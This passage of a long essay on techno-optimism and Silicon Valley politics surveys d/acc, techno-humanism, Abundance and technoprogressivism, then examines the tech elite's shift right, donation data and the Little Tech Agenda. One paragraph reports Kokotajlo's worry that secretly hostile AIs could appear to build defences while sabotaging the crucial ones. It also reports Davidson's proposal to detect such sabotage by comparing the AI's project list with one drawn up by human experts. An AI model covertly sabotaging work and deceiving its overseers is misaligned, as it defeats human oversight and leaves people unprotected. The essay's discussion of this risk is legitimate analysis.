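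Hoque's explanation is that they still need other people's cooperation. Nobody can uninvent AI, but building it everywhere takes land, energy, money and customers, and people can refuse to provide them. His example is nuclear power. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted more than 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but in March 2026 there were 96. The argument works well against authors who call rapid AI progress inevitable, but less well against Andreessen, who complains about the missing reactors himself and wrote the Manifesto partly because he thinks people can stop progress.

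Critics now often use the Manifesto as shorthand for the tech right, the founders and investors who allied with the American right in the 2020s. After Andreessen endorsed Trump in July 2024, few critics were likely to take the Manifesto's line about left-wing techno-optimists at face value.

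## What have other supporters of technology proposed instead?

Some techno-optimists are left-wing or liberal, and others are libertarians who are more cautious than Andreessen. They share his hope for technology but disagree with him about who should steer it, what the state should do, or who should benefit.

Jonathan Weber, who edited a magazine about the internet industry during the dot-com boom, mainly misses an older kind of optimism. In *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley* (Weber, 2026), he remembers a culture that was "equal parts liberal and libertarian", whose founders expected to make money and do good. He admits that much of this turned out to be empty talk. Google's guiding principle was "don't be evil", but it ended up with an illegal monopoly.

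### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the best-known alternative six weeks after the Manifesto. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he agrees with Andreessen about a lot. He thinks that delaying technology does enormous harm, that the last century's gains in life expectancy far outweigh even its wars, and that American regulators approve drugs much too slowly.

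Buterin disagrees with Andreessen that markets and technology form a spiral that only goes up. He sees several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the good ones. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research.

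The physicist Michael Nielsen traces the underlying idea to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, who thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential but could influence which technologies arrived first. Buterin added a preference for spreading power widely and called the result d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential.

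His argument for defence is partly political. People who can easily defend themselves can also govern themselves, while people who are easy to attack need a strong protector, who may never give up the power they hand over. His example is Switzerland, which leaves many decisions to its cantons and to referendums, and has mountains that discourage invaders. One country is weak evidence, and Afghanistan is also mountainous but isn't a liberal democracy. But the mechanism is plausible in everyday cases. If computers are hard to hack, for instance, the police have less reason to read everyone's messages to find hackers.

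By "defence" he doesn't mean the defence industry. He has mixed feelings about accelerationists' enthusiasm for weapons, because it assumes that the United States will be on the right side of most future wars. He has four kinds of protection in mind:

| Kind | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters and broken supply chains | Starlink's satellite internet, which helped keep Ukraine online |
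| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air |
| Cyber | Hackers and others whom nearly everyone would call attackers | A separate chip that guards a phone's secrets even if someone hacks the rest |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is attacking | Community Notes on X, which favours corrections that people across the political spectrum approve |

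Biology gives him his best case, because an air filter is almost useless to an attacker. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he answers a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with engineered viruses. He guesses that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

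Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to at most one, so the outbreak would stop growing. But Buterin estimates a total reduction of 10- to 20-fold, and at 10-fold measles would still spread. Multiplying the effects of the measures also assumes that they don't overlap, and a ceiling filter does little for two people talking face to face. Flu spreads far less easily than measles, however, so much weaker measures could stop it.

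### A tool for both sides

AI that finds security flaws in software is a harder test for d/acc, because both attackers and defenders can use it. Buterin argues that if only an attacker has such a tool, the attacker will find many flaws, but that once everyone has it, developers will use it to check their programs before releasing them.

A simple example shows why he might be right. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each run of the tool has a 90% chance of finding each one. An attacker who runs it once before the developer does will find about 90. But if the developer first runs the tool three times and fixes everything it finds, the expected number of flaws left is 100 × 0.1³, or 0.1, and about nine programs in ten would have none left. This assumes that no flaw is especially hard to find and that the repairs reach the people who use the program, but many old routers and hospital machines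 never get updates.

In *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026), Buterin puts his hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. He considers the attackers' current advantage temporary, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He wants each system to have a small core that developers prove correct, while everything else runs with as few permissions as possible. A proof covers only what is in the specification, so if the specification for a voting machine omits ballot secrecy, the proof won't ensure that votes stay secret.

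The security expert Bruce Schneier is less optimistic. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he expects a deluge of vulnerabilities in software and in other systems of rules. If that includes tax law, Buterin's answer works much less well, because only a legislature can repair a tax code, and it can't do so overnight as a developer can with a program.

The same tool can favour attack this year and defence a few years later, depending on who gets it first and how quickly they can act. Buterin accepts that some technologies shift in this way, so supporters of d/acc can't simply sort inventions into offensive and defensive ones and speed up the defensive ones. They also have to decide who gets early access. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model first to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This served Buterin's aim of helping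 defenders but partly worked against another of his aims, because one company chose which defenders to help.

### Is there enough time, and who pays?

AI safety researchers objected that building all these defences won't be enough if very powerful AI is only a few years away, rather than fifty, and that people will also have to slow down the dangerous part. Buterin found this objection the most compelling and largely accepts it. He thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three.

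*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) suggests starting with legal liability. Users, and the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, would pay for the damage it does. So might the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security. An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to predict which models will be dangerous. But it deters people only from harms they could survive and pay for, which excludes human extinction.

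If that proved too weak, he would support a way of pausing AI through its hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would authorise either every chip or none, so that no army could get an exemption. In an emergency, the pause would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The design is clever, but any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which fits poorly with his support for decentralisation. He calls both measures stopgaps because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier.

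Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario that Buterin criticised, agreed with him that a single dominant AI would be dangerous. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he asked who would build the defences if the most capable AIs were all secretly hostile. Such AIs could appear to work on many defensive projects while neglecting the few that might stop them. Tom Davidson replied that developers could compare the AI's list of promising projects with one from human experts and look for suspicious gaps. That might catch clumsy sabotage, but Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the gaps meant.

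Kokotajlo's objection is a good argument against relying on d/acc alone, but it is also a reason to start early. People can install air filters and secure their computers now, before any AI can sabotage the work, though it is less certain that they will. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before it was needed.

Money may be a larger obstacle to Buterin's plan. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) objects that Buterin doesn't say how markets would have to change to reward the right inventions. The LessWrong post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that the plan relies on builders approving of one another's good behaviour, and that incentives often reshape a culture. Weber's account of Silicon Valley since the 1990s supports this worry.

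Some defensive products can make money, and 80,000 Hours has advertised a programme for founders who want to build them. Open-source vaccines are harder to sell because anyone may copy them. For such work, Buterin has since proposed "deep funding", in which human jurors judge how much some projects contributed to others, and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of projects. This method might allocate money well, but it still needs someone to provide the money.

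### Techno-humanism

Jason Crawford, a former software engineer who runs the nonprofit Roots of Progress Institute, is closer to Andreessen. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he argues that technology is good only because it ultimately promotes human well-being. He published the book online in chapters, finishing in October 2025, and MIT Press plans to publish a revised version.

Crawford disagrees most sharply with the founders of e/acc, who profess no special loyalty to biological life. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man* (Crawford), he borrows the psychologist Steven Pinker's definition of humanism as maximising human flourishing, which includes health, happiness, freedom, knowledge and love. A galaxy full of busy machines and no people would not meet that standard. He also rejects the idea that progress runs by itself, writing in *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*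 (Crawford) that it "happens through choice and effort". Freethink's *Jason Crawford* summarises his remedy as reforming the laws, institutions and culture that once drove progress.

Crawford has elsewhere called himself a "solutionist", meaning someone who takes problems seriously and expects people to solve them. One of his examples is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world was running out of nitrogen fertiliser and urged chemists to make it from the air. German chemists did so within about fifteen years, and their process now helps feed billions of people. From 1915 it also helped Germany make explosives for the First World War.

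Human flourishing is a sensible standard for judging that process afterwards, but it would have been little help to someone deciding in 1898 whether to speed it up. It also doesn't settle who decides when parts of flourishing conflict, as when a dangerous drug gives people more freedom and worse health. And since technology has to serve people only "ultimately", an optimist can excuse a lot of harm in the meantime. Crawford gives a better reason than e/acc for wanting progress, but less guidance than Buterin on which inventions should come first.

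### Abundance

Ezra Klein called Andreessen's politics "reactionary futurism" but agrees with him that America builds too little. In *Abundance*, published in March 2025, Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson argue that the country has chosen many of its shortages, especially of housing and clean energy. They blame zoning rules and environmental reviews that let almost anyone delay a project, and governments that load each project with extra goals while lacking the expert staff to manage it.

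Klein and Thompson's main example is California's high-speed railway. Voters approved it in 2008, when the state expected to spend about $33 billion and open the line by 2020. The estimate has since passed $100 billion, and no passenger has ridden it. Klein and Thompson want the state to become good at building railways, whereas a libertarian might conclude that it should stop building them. They point to Operation Warp Speed, in which the federal government paid for trials and ordered Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Private companies made the vaccines, but the government removed much of their financial risk and gave the doses away.

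This is close to the reply Andreessen invited in 2020, when he challenged the left to show that the public sector could do better. The resulting policies are simpler zoning, faster reviews, more engineers in government, and public funding for risky research and for products the market would supply too slowly.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout objected in the *Washington Monthly* that the book is ambiguous about how much deregulation it supports and neglects the power of large companies. The ambiguity matters because many of the rules at issue were introduced to protect people whose neighbourhoods governments had bulldozed for motorways. On housing, though, the evidence supports Klein and Thompson. Rents in Austin, Texas, fell by roughly a fifth after a building boom. It's much less clear that faster permits would fix a market in which one company controls the supply.

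### Technoprogressivism

James Hughes, a sociologist who has long made a left-wing case for transhumanism, wants to change who controls technology. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (Hughes, 2026), a speech he gave in London that September, he accuses Thiel, Andreessen and Musk of "technofascism" and the left of technophobia. He says that if progressives offer workers only lower consumption while billionaires promise limitless energy and longer lives, the billionaires get "an ideological monopoly over hope".

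He argues that technology's benefits belong to everyone because it comes from centuries of collective work. He therefore wants democratic institutions to regulate it and share its benefits as public goods. He proposes a "stack" of policies that starts with computing infrastructure and ends with each person's freedom to direct their own life. His model is European social democracy, with strong civil liberties and checks on corporate power.

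The weak point in Hughes's position is that a state that controls AI infrastructure would hand it to whoever wins the next election, and he warns that the far right is rising. He could answer that courts and civil liberties would limit the damage, but he also thinks his opponents are carrying out a "slow coup" against such institutions. Buterin has the better answer because he wants protections that work even when the wrong people are in charge, though Hughes says more plainly who should get the gains.

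The five positions differ most over what governments should do:

| Position | Who directs technology? | What is regulation for? | Who receives the gains? | How should people handle catastrophic risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Manifesto | Entrepreneurs, guided by buyers | Mostly an obstacle to progress | Mainly buyers, through lower prices | Reject "existential risk" as a bad idea and build more technology |
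| d/acc | Many independent builders who favour defence | Making people pay for harm, and slowing the riskiest AI | Everyone, through open tools and wide access | Build defences early, spread power and keep a hardware pause in reserve |
| Techno-humanism | People who choose to pursue progress for human well-being | Supporting progress, after reform | Humanity in general | Treat them as problems to solve |
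| Abundance | Governments set goals; agencies and companies build | Protecting the public without blocking what it needs | The public, especially people short of housing and energy | Build clean energy and fund vaccines; little on AI |
| Technoprogressivism | Democratic institutions | Keeping technology accountable and preventing concentrated power | Everyone, as public goods | Regulate through democratic institutions |

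## Did the tech sector move to the right, and why?

Part of the tech sector moved to the right between 2020 and 2024, when a small number of very rich investors and founders went over to the Republicans, some of them after decades of supporting Democrats. Most people who work for technology companies did not make this shift. Journalists often call both groups "Silicon Valley", but the sector includes four kinds of people who have different interests and behaved differently: investors, who supply the money; founders, who start companies and usually own large stakes in them; executives, who run the big established firms; and employees, who work for pay. Some people, such as Elon Musk, belong to more than one group.

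### What founders believed in 2017

The best evidence about founders predates the manifestos of the 2020s. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed technology founders and chief executives in the last week of February 2017. They contacted 4,245 people chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 691 who replied, they kept the roughly 600 who were US citizens or residents, most of them millionaires. They put the same questions to 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public.

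The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. They wanted universal health care even if it raised taxes (82%) and higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year (83%). But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted trade unions to have less influence, against only 18% of Democratic donors. The political scientists then asked everyone to choose among four positions:

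| Position | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Don't regulate tightly, but do tax the wealthy | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, but don't tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

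Only 23.5% of founders said they would like to live in a society where government provides nothing but defence and police. Some 44% of ordinary Democrats agreed with this strongly libertarian statement, but about 90% of ordinary Democrats also wanted to tax the wealthy for social programmes, so many must have endorsed both. The table is a safer guide, and the result for founders is nearly the same, with about a fifth opposing both regulation and redistribution.

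Founders gain from light regulation, so the survey included an experiment to test whether they also believed in it. Half of them judged Uber's practice of raising fares when demand is high, and 93% called it fair. The other half judged florists who raise their prices on holidays, and 96% called that fair, while most of the public disagreed. Founders have no stake in florists' prices, so their view looks like a real principle. It was also an easy principle to hold, because nobody asked them to apply it against their own interests.

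Support for light regulation with redistribution seems to start early. In 2018, 57% of computer science students at Stanford chose it, compared with 39% of biology students. Gregory Ferenstein, one of the three researchers, argues in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics* that an unusual optimism about the future unites these opinions. He adds that 80% of the founders put economic growth ahead of policies that would secure equality but slow growth.

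The survey has two limitations. It covered fairly typical successful founders, not billionaires or venture capitalists. It also took place a few weeks after Trump's first travel ban, which many technology companies fought in court, so it may have measured founders' opinion of him at its lowest. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023) guessed that the technology elite had since moved right on Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence for this. He also predicted that an industry that fit in neither party might lose influence, but fourteen months later JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, was vice president.

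Tech workers have different politics from their bosses. "Liberal and anti-establishment", a study by Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, describes American tech workers as culturally liberal and distrustful of the establishment. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, the researchers say that firms must heed these liberal values because the workers are so skilled. That argument became less convincing after the mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023. In surveys from other countries, tech workers are also culturally liberal but don't share the Americans' distrust of the establishment.

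### Who gave to whom

Donations show which causes people cared about enough to fund. Venture capitalists gave $37 million in the 2016 elections, a record at the time, and nearly twice as much in 2020, according to WRAL TechWire. For 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) counted gifts from the most influential investors, and the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024) reported totals for the communications and electronics sector. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* covered the employees of large companies, and Jones (2024) reported Musk's spending in *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics*.

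| Donors | Election and date | Amount | Share to Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital industry | 2020, to 23 October | $69.7 million | 79% |
| Most influential venture capitalists | 2024, to June | $14.7 million | 81% |
| Communications and electronics sector | 2024 presidential race, to May | $25.8 million | 72% |
| Employees of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, with owners and families | 2024, Harris against Trump | $6.3 million | 95% |
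| Elon Musk | 2024, to late October | Over $75 million | None |

By late October, Musk alone had spent about twelve times as much as the employees of those five companies had given Harris, and his total for the elections eventually reached roughly $290 million. The industry therefore looks Democratic when measured by number of donors, but may look Republican when measured by dollars. Jones found that Musk's own staff at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, mostly in small sums. The Los Angeles Times found that only about 3% of donors in the area who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the next election.

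Sector totals can also hide individual donors who moved to the right. About 80% of the communications and electronics sector's donations in the 2024 cycle went to Democrats, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025). But OpenSecrets, which uses this category, counts venture capitalists under finance, and it isn't obvious how to classify Elon Musk, whose companies make cars and rockets. According to FlowingData (2025), the *Washington Post* looked instead at the 100 wealthiest Americans and found that many of the richest people in technology had swung to the Republicans.

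Investors were never as Democratic as employees. Over the 11 years that Pirate Wires examined, the top venture capitalists gave Democrats only 20% more than Republicans, a split of about 55 to 45. In 2024 investors divided publicly. More than 700 of them backed Harris, and Leslie Feinzaig, who organised the group, made a business argument for her, telling Fortune (2024) that startups struggle in "an unpredictable institutional environment".

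Executives of large firms are harder to classify politically because they tend to give to both parties, according to Fortune (2024), which reviewed federal records back to 2020. The visible change among executives came after the election, when Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and several technology chiefs attended.

The investor David Sacks, who held a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024, instead attributed the lopsided donations to "preference falsification" in Silicon Valley, meaning that many people hid what they really thought. Federal filings list the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so a conservative engineer had a reason not to donate. But voting is secret, and the results barely support Sacks's explanation. In Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, Harris beat Trump by 68% to 28%, according to Fortune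 (2025). Joe Biden had won more than 72% there in 2020. The Democratic lead shrank by about seven points, slightly more than in the whole country but less than in the rest of California. Many people in the county don't work in technology, but a large hidden shift to the right among those who do should have changed the result more.

### The case for self-interest

The New York Review of Books pointed out in September 2024 that nearly all of Trump's prominent supporters in Silicon Valley were venture capitalists. Their business was doing badly. American venture funds raised $173 billion in 2022 and 60% less in 2023. Interest rates had risen, few startups were going public, and large companies were buying fewer of them, partly because Biden's regulators objected to mergers. Venture capitalists need to sell their stakes in startups to return money to the pension funds and universities that invest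 with them.

Cryptocurrency is the clearest case of financial interest drawing tech investors to Trump. Gary Gensler, whom Biden chose to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission, treated most digital currencies as securities and sued companies that sold them without following securities law. Trump promised to fire him, which gave investors with large crypto holdings a reason to support Trump whatever their political philosophy. But this explains little beyond the crypto investors. Musk had many other reasons, and the executives of Google and Microsoft had little at stake in Gensler's crypto policy.

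Antitrust policy is a weaker explanation. Andreessen complained both that the White House favoured big technology companies and that it stopped them from buying startups, a contradiction The New York Review of Books attributes to his business. A venture capitalist can get rich by funding a startup that becomes the next Google or by selling one to Google. Trump was also not certain to loosen antitrust enforcement. His first administration had brought the big monopoly cases against Google and Facebook in 2020, and his running mate, JD Vance, had praised Biden's chief antitrust regulator and wanted to break up Google.

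Andreessen also objected to Biden's proposal that households worth more than $100 million pay at least 25% tax on their income, including any rise in the value of assets they hadn't sold. A founder whose company rose in value might owe tax on gains they hadn't yet received. "Venture capital just ends," Andreessen told listeners, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), and he called the plan "the final straw". Private companies are hard to value every year, and investors would no longer have had the final say on what their startups were worth. But the proposal let people whose wealth was mostly in shares they couldn't easily sell defer the tax on those shares, for a charge, and it had almost no chance of passing Congress. It also differed from the taxes that founders supported in 2017, which fell on money people had received.

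Self-interest explains the timing and the choice of candidate fairly well. It explains less well why employees didn't follow. Many of them own shares in their companies and would also gain if startups sold for more, yet they kept donating to Democrats.

### Andreessen's own account

In Andreessen's account of his move to the right, business was a secondary reason. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, recorded after the 2024 election, he describes an unspoken bargain from the 1990s that he calls "the Deal". If an entrepreneur built a company, made a fortune and gave it to charity, the press admired him, Democratic governments helped him and he got a good obituary when he died. Andreessen supported Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, with what he calls a brief detour to Mitt Romney in 2012.

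He dates the breakdown to 2013. In his account, wars, the financial crisis and Occupy Wall Street had radicalised a generation of students, who then took jobs at technology companies and began to campaign inside them. He was on Facebook's board, and says he was present when social media companies first tried to define hate speech and misinformation. He says everyone assured him that this would be easy, but he thinks it led to political censorship.

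Tech companies did come into conflict with their employees, whoever caused it. The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* described in 2019 how Google's workers had organised a walkout and a campaign against the company's work for the Pentagon. They named cafeteria staff, striking teachers and McDonald's workers as their models, so they saw themselves as part of a labour movement and not only as the products of radical universities. Founders who already disliked unions probably minded this more than a tax. The conflict also offers a reason why bosses and employees would move apart politically, which self-interest alone doesn't.

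The pandemic added to the grievances. In May 2020 Musk reopened Tesla's California factory in defiance of a county health order, and the next year he moved the company's headquarters to Texas.

By his own account, Andreessen moved to the right gradually. He voted for Hillary Clinton three years after he says the trouble began, because he thought "traditional awful is better than radical awful". He started to have doubts in 2018 or 2019 and lost patience only after 2020. His doubts therefore began too early to have been caused by the tax proposal or by Gensler, who took office in 2021, though either could have completed the shift. Andreessen was also advising the winner of the 2024 election by the time he gave this account, and people who change sides usually prefer to remember doing so on principle. His account is better evidence of what annoyed him than of how much each annoyance mattered.

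### Access and respect

Some of the new Republicans wanted politicians to listen to them. Biden left Musk out of a White House meeting of electric-car makers in August 2021, reportedly because Tesla opposed unions. Horowitz recalled that Obama "was always interested in what business had to say". The New York Review of Books concludes that technology founders resented being ignored by Biden after Clinton and Obama had treated them as heroes.

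The Daily Economy's *Is Silicon Valley Shifting Right, Or Just Toward Power?* limits the rightward shift mostly to executives, founders and venture capitalists. A wish for access to power fits the executives best. Most of them said little during the campaign and came forward only after Trump had won, which suggests that they wanted good relations with the government but had no strong view about who should run it.

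The theory that tech leaders moved right for business reasons fits Peter Thiel worst. He supported Trump in 2016, when it made him unpopular with nearly everyone he knew in the industry, and gave nothing to the 2024 campaign, when it would have been easy. It doesn't fit Alexander Karp either. His company, Palantir, stood to gain government contracts from a Trump victory, but he was still a Democrat in 2024. The Argument accepts that Andreessen and Horowitz seem to have changed sides for deregulation, but disputes that the tech right as a whole did.

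### Was there a shift at all?

Nadia Asparouhova thinks the idea of a rightward shift gets the history wrong. In *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, summer 2025), she uses the 2017 survey to argue that technology's leaders never fully agreed with the Democrats, even under Obama. She also denies that they were ever libertarians. In her view, they want to release individual talent for everyone's benefit, and they want a government that can get things done. She considers this closer to Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a strong national government, than to Thomas Jefferson, who feared one.

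Other accounts trace the sector's right-wing politics further back. Santa Clara County voted Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984, when engineers who had grown rich from Cold War contracts ran the Valley. Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* emphasises George Gilder, who promoted a cult of the entrepreneur that Silicon Valley's executives and investors took up during the dot-com boom. City Journal disagrees, and describes the leading figures of the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s as left-liberals or left-libertarians. Andreessen's recollections partly reconcile these accounts. He recalls that when he arrived in the 1990s, the Republicans from the chip companies were retiring and almost everyone under 50 was a Democrat.

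Asparouhova's argument explains why a break was possible, but not why it came when it did. It also relies partly on a broad definition of "tech" that includes effective altruists, tech ethicists, academics and journalists, and a group that broad can hardly move in any one direction. Switching parties is also a political shift, even if nobody's opinions changed, and only 9% of the founders in 2017 had supported Trump.

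As her essay suggests, a founder can switch parties without changing his views. Six in ten founders agreed with Democrats about taxing the wealthy and with Republicans about regulation. Under Obama, they could support Democrats with little conflict over regulation because his administration mostly left technology companies alone. Once Biden's regulators began to act on crypto, mergers and AI, these founders had to decide whether taxation or regulation mattered more to them.

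### Did the manifestos change anyone's mind?

To show that a manifesto changed minds rather than expressed opinions its readers already held, a researcher would have to know what they thought before they read it. One way would be to ask the same founders the 2017 questions again, along with whether they had read Andreessen's Manifesto. If readers' views had moved further than those of similar people who hadn't read it, that would suggest that it influenced them, although people who already liked the ideas were more likely to read it. An experiment would be better evidence. Half of a group of computer science students could read the Manifesto and half an unrelated essay, and both could answer questions about AI regulation a month later. Messages from the time in which an investor attributed a new donation to something he had read would also be some evidence.

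The surveys and donation records described above can't show whether the manifestos moved the sector to the right, since none of them recorded what people had read. But the timing of the changes they show mostly counts against the manifestos as a cause. Founders opposed regulation and put growth first in 2017, so on those subjects Andreessen was telling many of them what they already believed. Judging by Stanford's students, the 22-year-old he wrote for probably believed it too. Startup founders were telling Noah Smith in 2022 that the industry was moving towards Trump, according to Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*. In October 2022, The Information's *Follow the Money* reported that employees of four big companies were giving a slightly larger share to conservatives than in the two previous elections. Andreessen published the Manifesto in October 2023. In June 2024, the top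 venture capitalists were still giving Democrats more than four dollars for every dollar they gave Republicans.

A defender could fairly answer that the Manifesto wasn't a Republican text, so we shouldn't expect its influence to show up in donations to Republicans. Asparouhova didn't treat it as the industry's shared programme, and wrote in 2025 that the industry might not yet be ready to agree on a new manifesto.

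If the manifestos had an effect, it was probably on founders' priorities. A founder who favours both universal health care and light regulation may start to care more about regulation after reading that slowing AI amounts to murder. In one of their early trial surveys, Broockman and colleagues asked founders to pick the three policy areas that mattered most to them. Founders were more likely than the public to choose subjects such as education, the environment, infrastructure and health care. Repeating the question would be a fairly easy way to check whether regulation has since moved up the list.

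## How did investors turn the ideas into campaigns, and did the campaigns win?

Andreessen and Horowitz have publicly named regulation as their top concern. In December 2023, two months after the Manifesto appeared, Horowitz announced that their firm would start donating to "techno-optimist" candidates. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that by July 2024 the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees, most of it to the cryptocurrency industry's main committee. By then, the two men had also given their cause a less philosophical name, the "Little Tech Agenda".

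### The Little Tech Agenda

The new name was Little Tech, meaning startups as opposed to large established technology companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy "the #1 threat" to startups. They are talking about startups as a group, since a bad law can hurt all of them at once, even though most startups fail because they can't find enough customers or run out of money.

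Their argument depends on regulatory capture, which Andreessen had blamed only in passing in 2020. They say that once a startup grows into a large company, it can afford lobbyists and asks the government for rules that it can easily meet and newcomers can't. Without new rivals, it has little reason to improve its products. Productivity and incomes then grow more slowly, and politics becomes a fight in which each group can gain only at another's expense. As evidence, they cite slow productivity growth and the rising prices of health care, education and housing. Andreessen had complained about both before, and they now call them "sure signs of regulatory capture".

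Regulatory capture happens, but high prices aren't a sure sign of it. A teacher can't teach many more children in an hour than in 1970, while a factory worker can make far more goods. Schools have to pay teachers enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work, so schooling gets more expensive compared with goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it would raise the price of schools and hospitals even if nobody regulated them.

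Andreessen and Horowitz complain that federal agencies harass crypto companies, press banks to drop startups they dislike, stop large companies from buying startups, and buy weapons mainly from old contractors. They oppose Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains and want looser rules in health care, education and housing. They also want more nuclear power, more skilled immigrants, and a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad. That program is industrial policy, which a strict libertarian would reject.

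In the Manifesto, Andreessen called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Nine months later, he and Horowitz quoted an old Soviet joke that you may not be interested in politics, but politics is interested in you. Regardless of politicians' party or views on other issues, the two pledged to support those who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with anyone in between.

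The agenda is more modest than the Manifesto in some ways. It opposes regulators and large companies, but no longer lists sustainability and tech ethics as enemies. It is also easier to test, because an economist can check whether a regulation reduced the number of new companies. But the promise to judge candidates on a single issue leaves out some things that the Manifesto praised. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that he wanted liberal democracies to be strong, yet the 2024 promise gives no weight to a candidate's respect for elections and courts.

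The remedy is also somewhat circular. The two investors blame capture on big companies' influence in Washington, and they propose to acquire influence of their own. They can fairly reply that startups will otherwise have no one to speak for them. One way to tell a defence of startups from another attempt at capture is to ask whether a policy would help startups that Andreessen Horowitz has no stake in. More visas for engineers would easily pass this test. Karpf thinks the agenda as a whole fails the test. He calls it a wish list for the firm's portfolio, with light rules for its crypto and AI companies and government contracts for others. That is too harsh on the text, which covers everything from housing to reactors, but the donations support him, since most of the firm's political money had gone to crypto.

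### The endorsement

On 16 July 2024, three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump, the two investors endorsed him on their podcast. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates' policies on crypto, AI and taxes. They read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI, which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Horowitz thought Biden's staff had made AI too complicated and preferred Trump's view, which he remembered as "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". He compared Biden's approach to banning cars because someone might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour. Biden's order banned no models, so a fairer comparison would be requiring carmakers to report their crash test results.

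Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that Andreessen and Horowitz really wanted access, and much of what he quotes supports him. Horowitz said that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that Gary Gensler had ignored at least six requests for a meeting, even after Horowitz got Gensler's office mate at MIT to help. Trump, by contrast, gave them a three-hour dinner at his golf club in New Jersey, and Ivanka Trump and her children had visited Horowitz's house. Still, the two men had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so the administration had not shut them out. Masnick also says that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but in the passage he quotes, Andreessen says only that they "confirmed" it with him.

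Masnick's better evidence comes from June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted several new AI models. He says neither investor complained as they had about Biden's milder order, which is hard to reconcile with their promise to judge politicians on one issue. But Masnick was writing only weeks after the restrictions began, and people with good access to the administration may prefer to complain in private.

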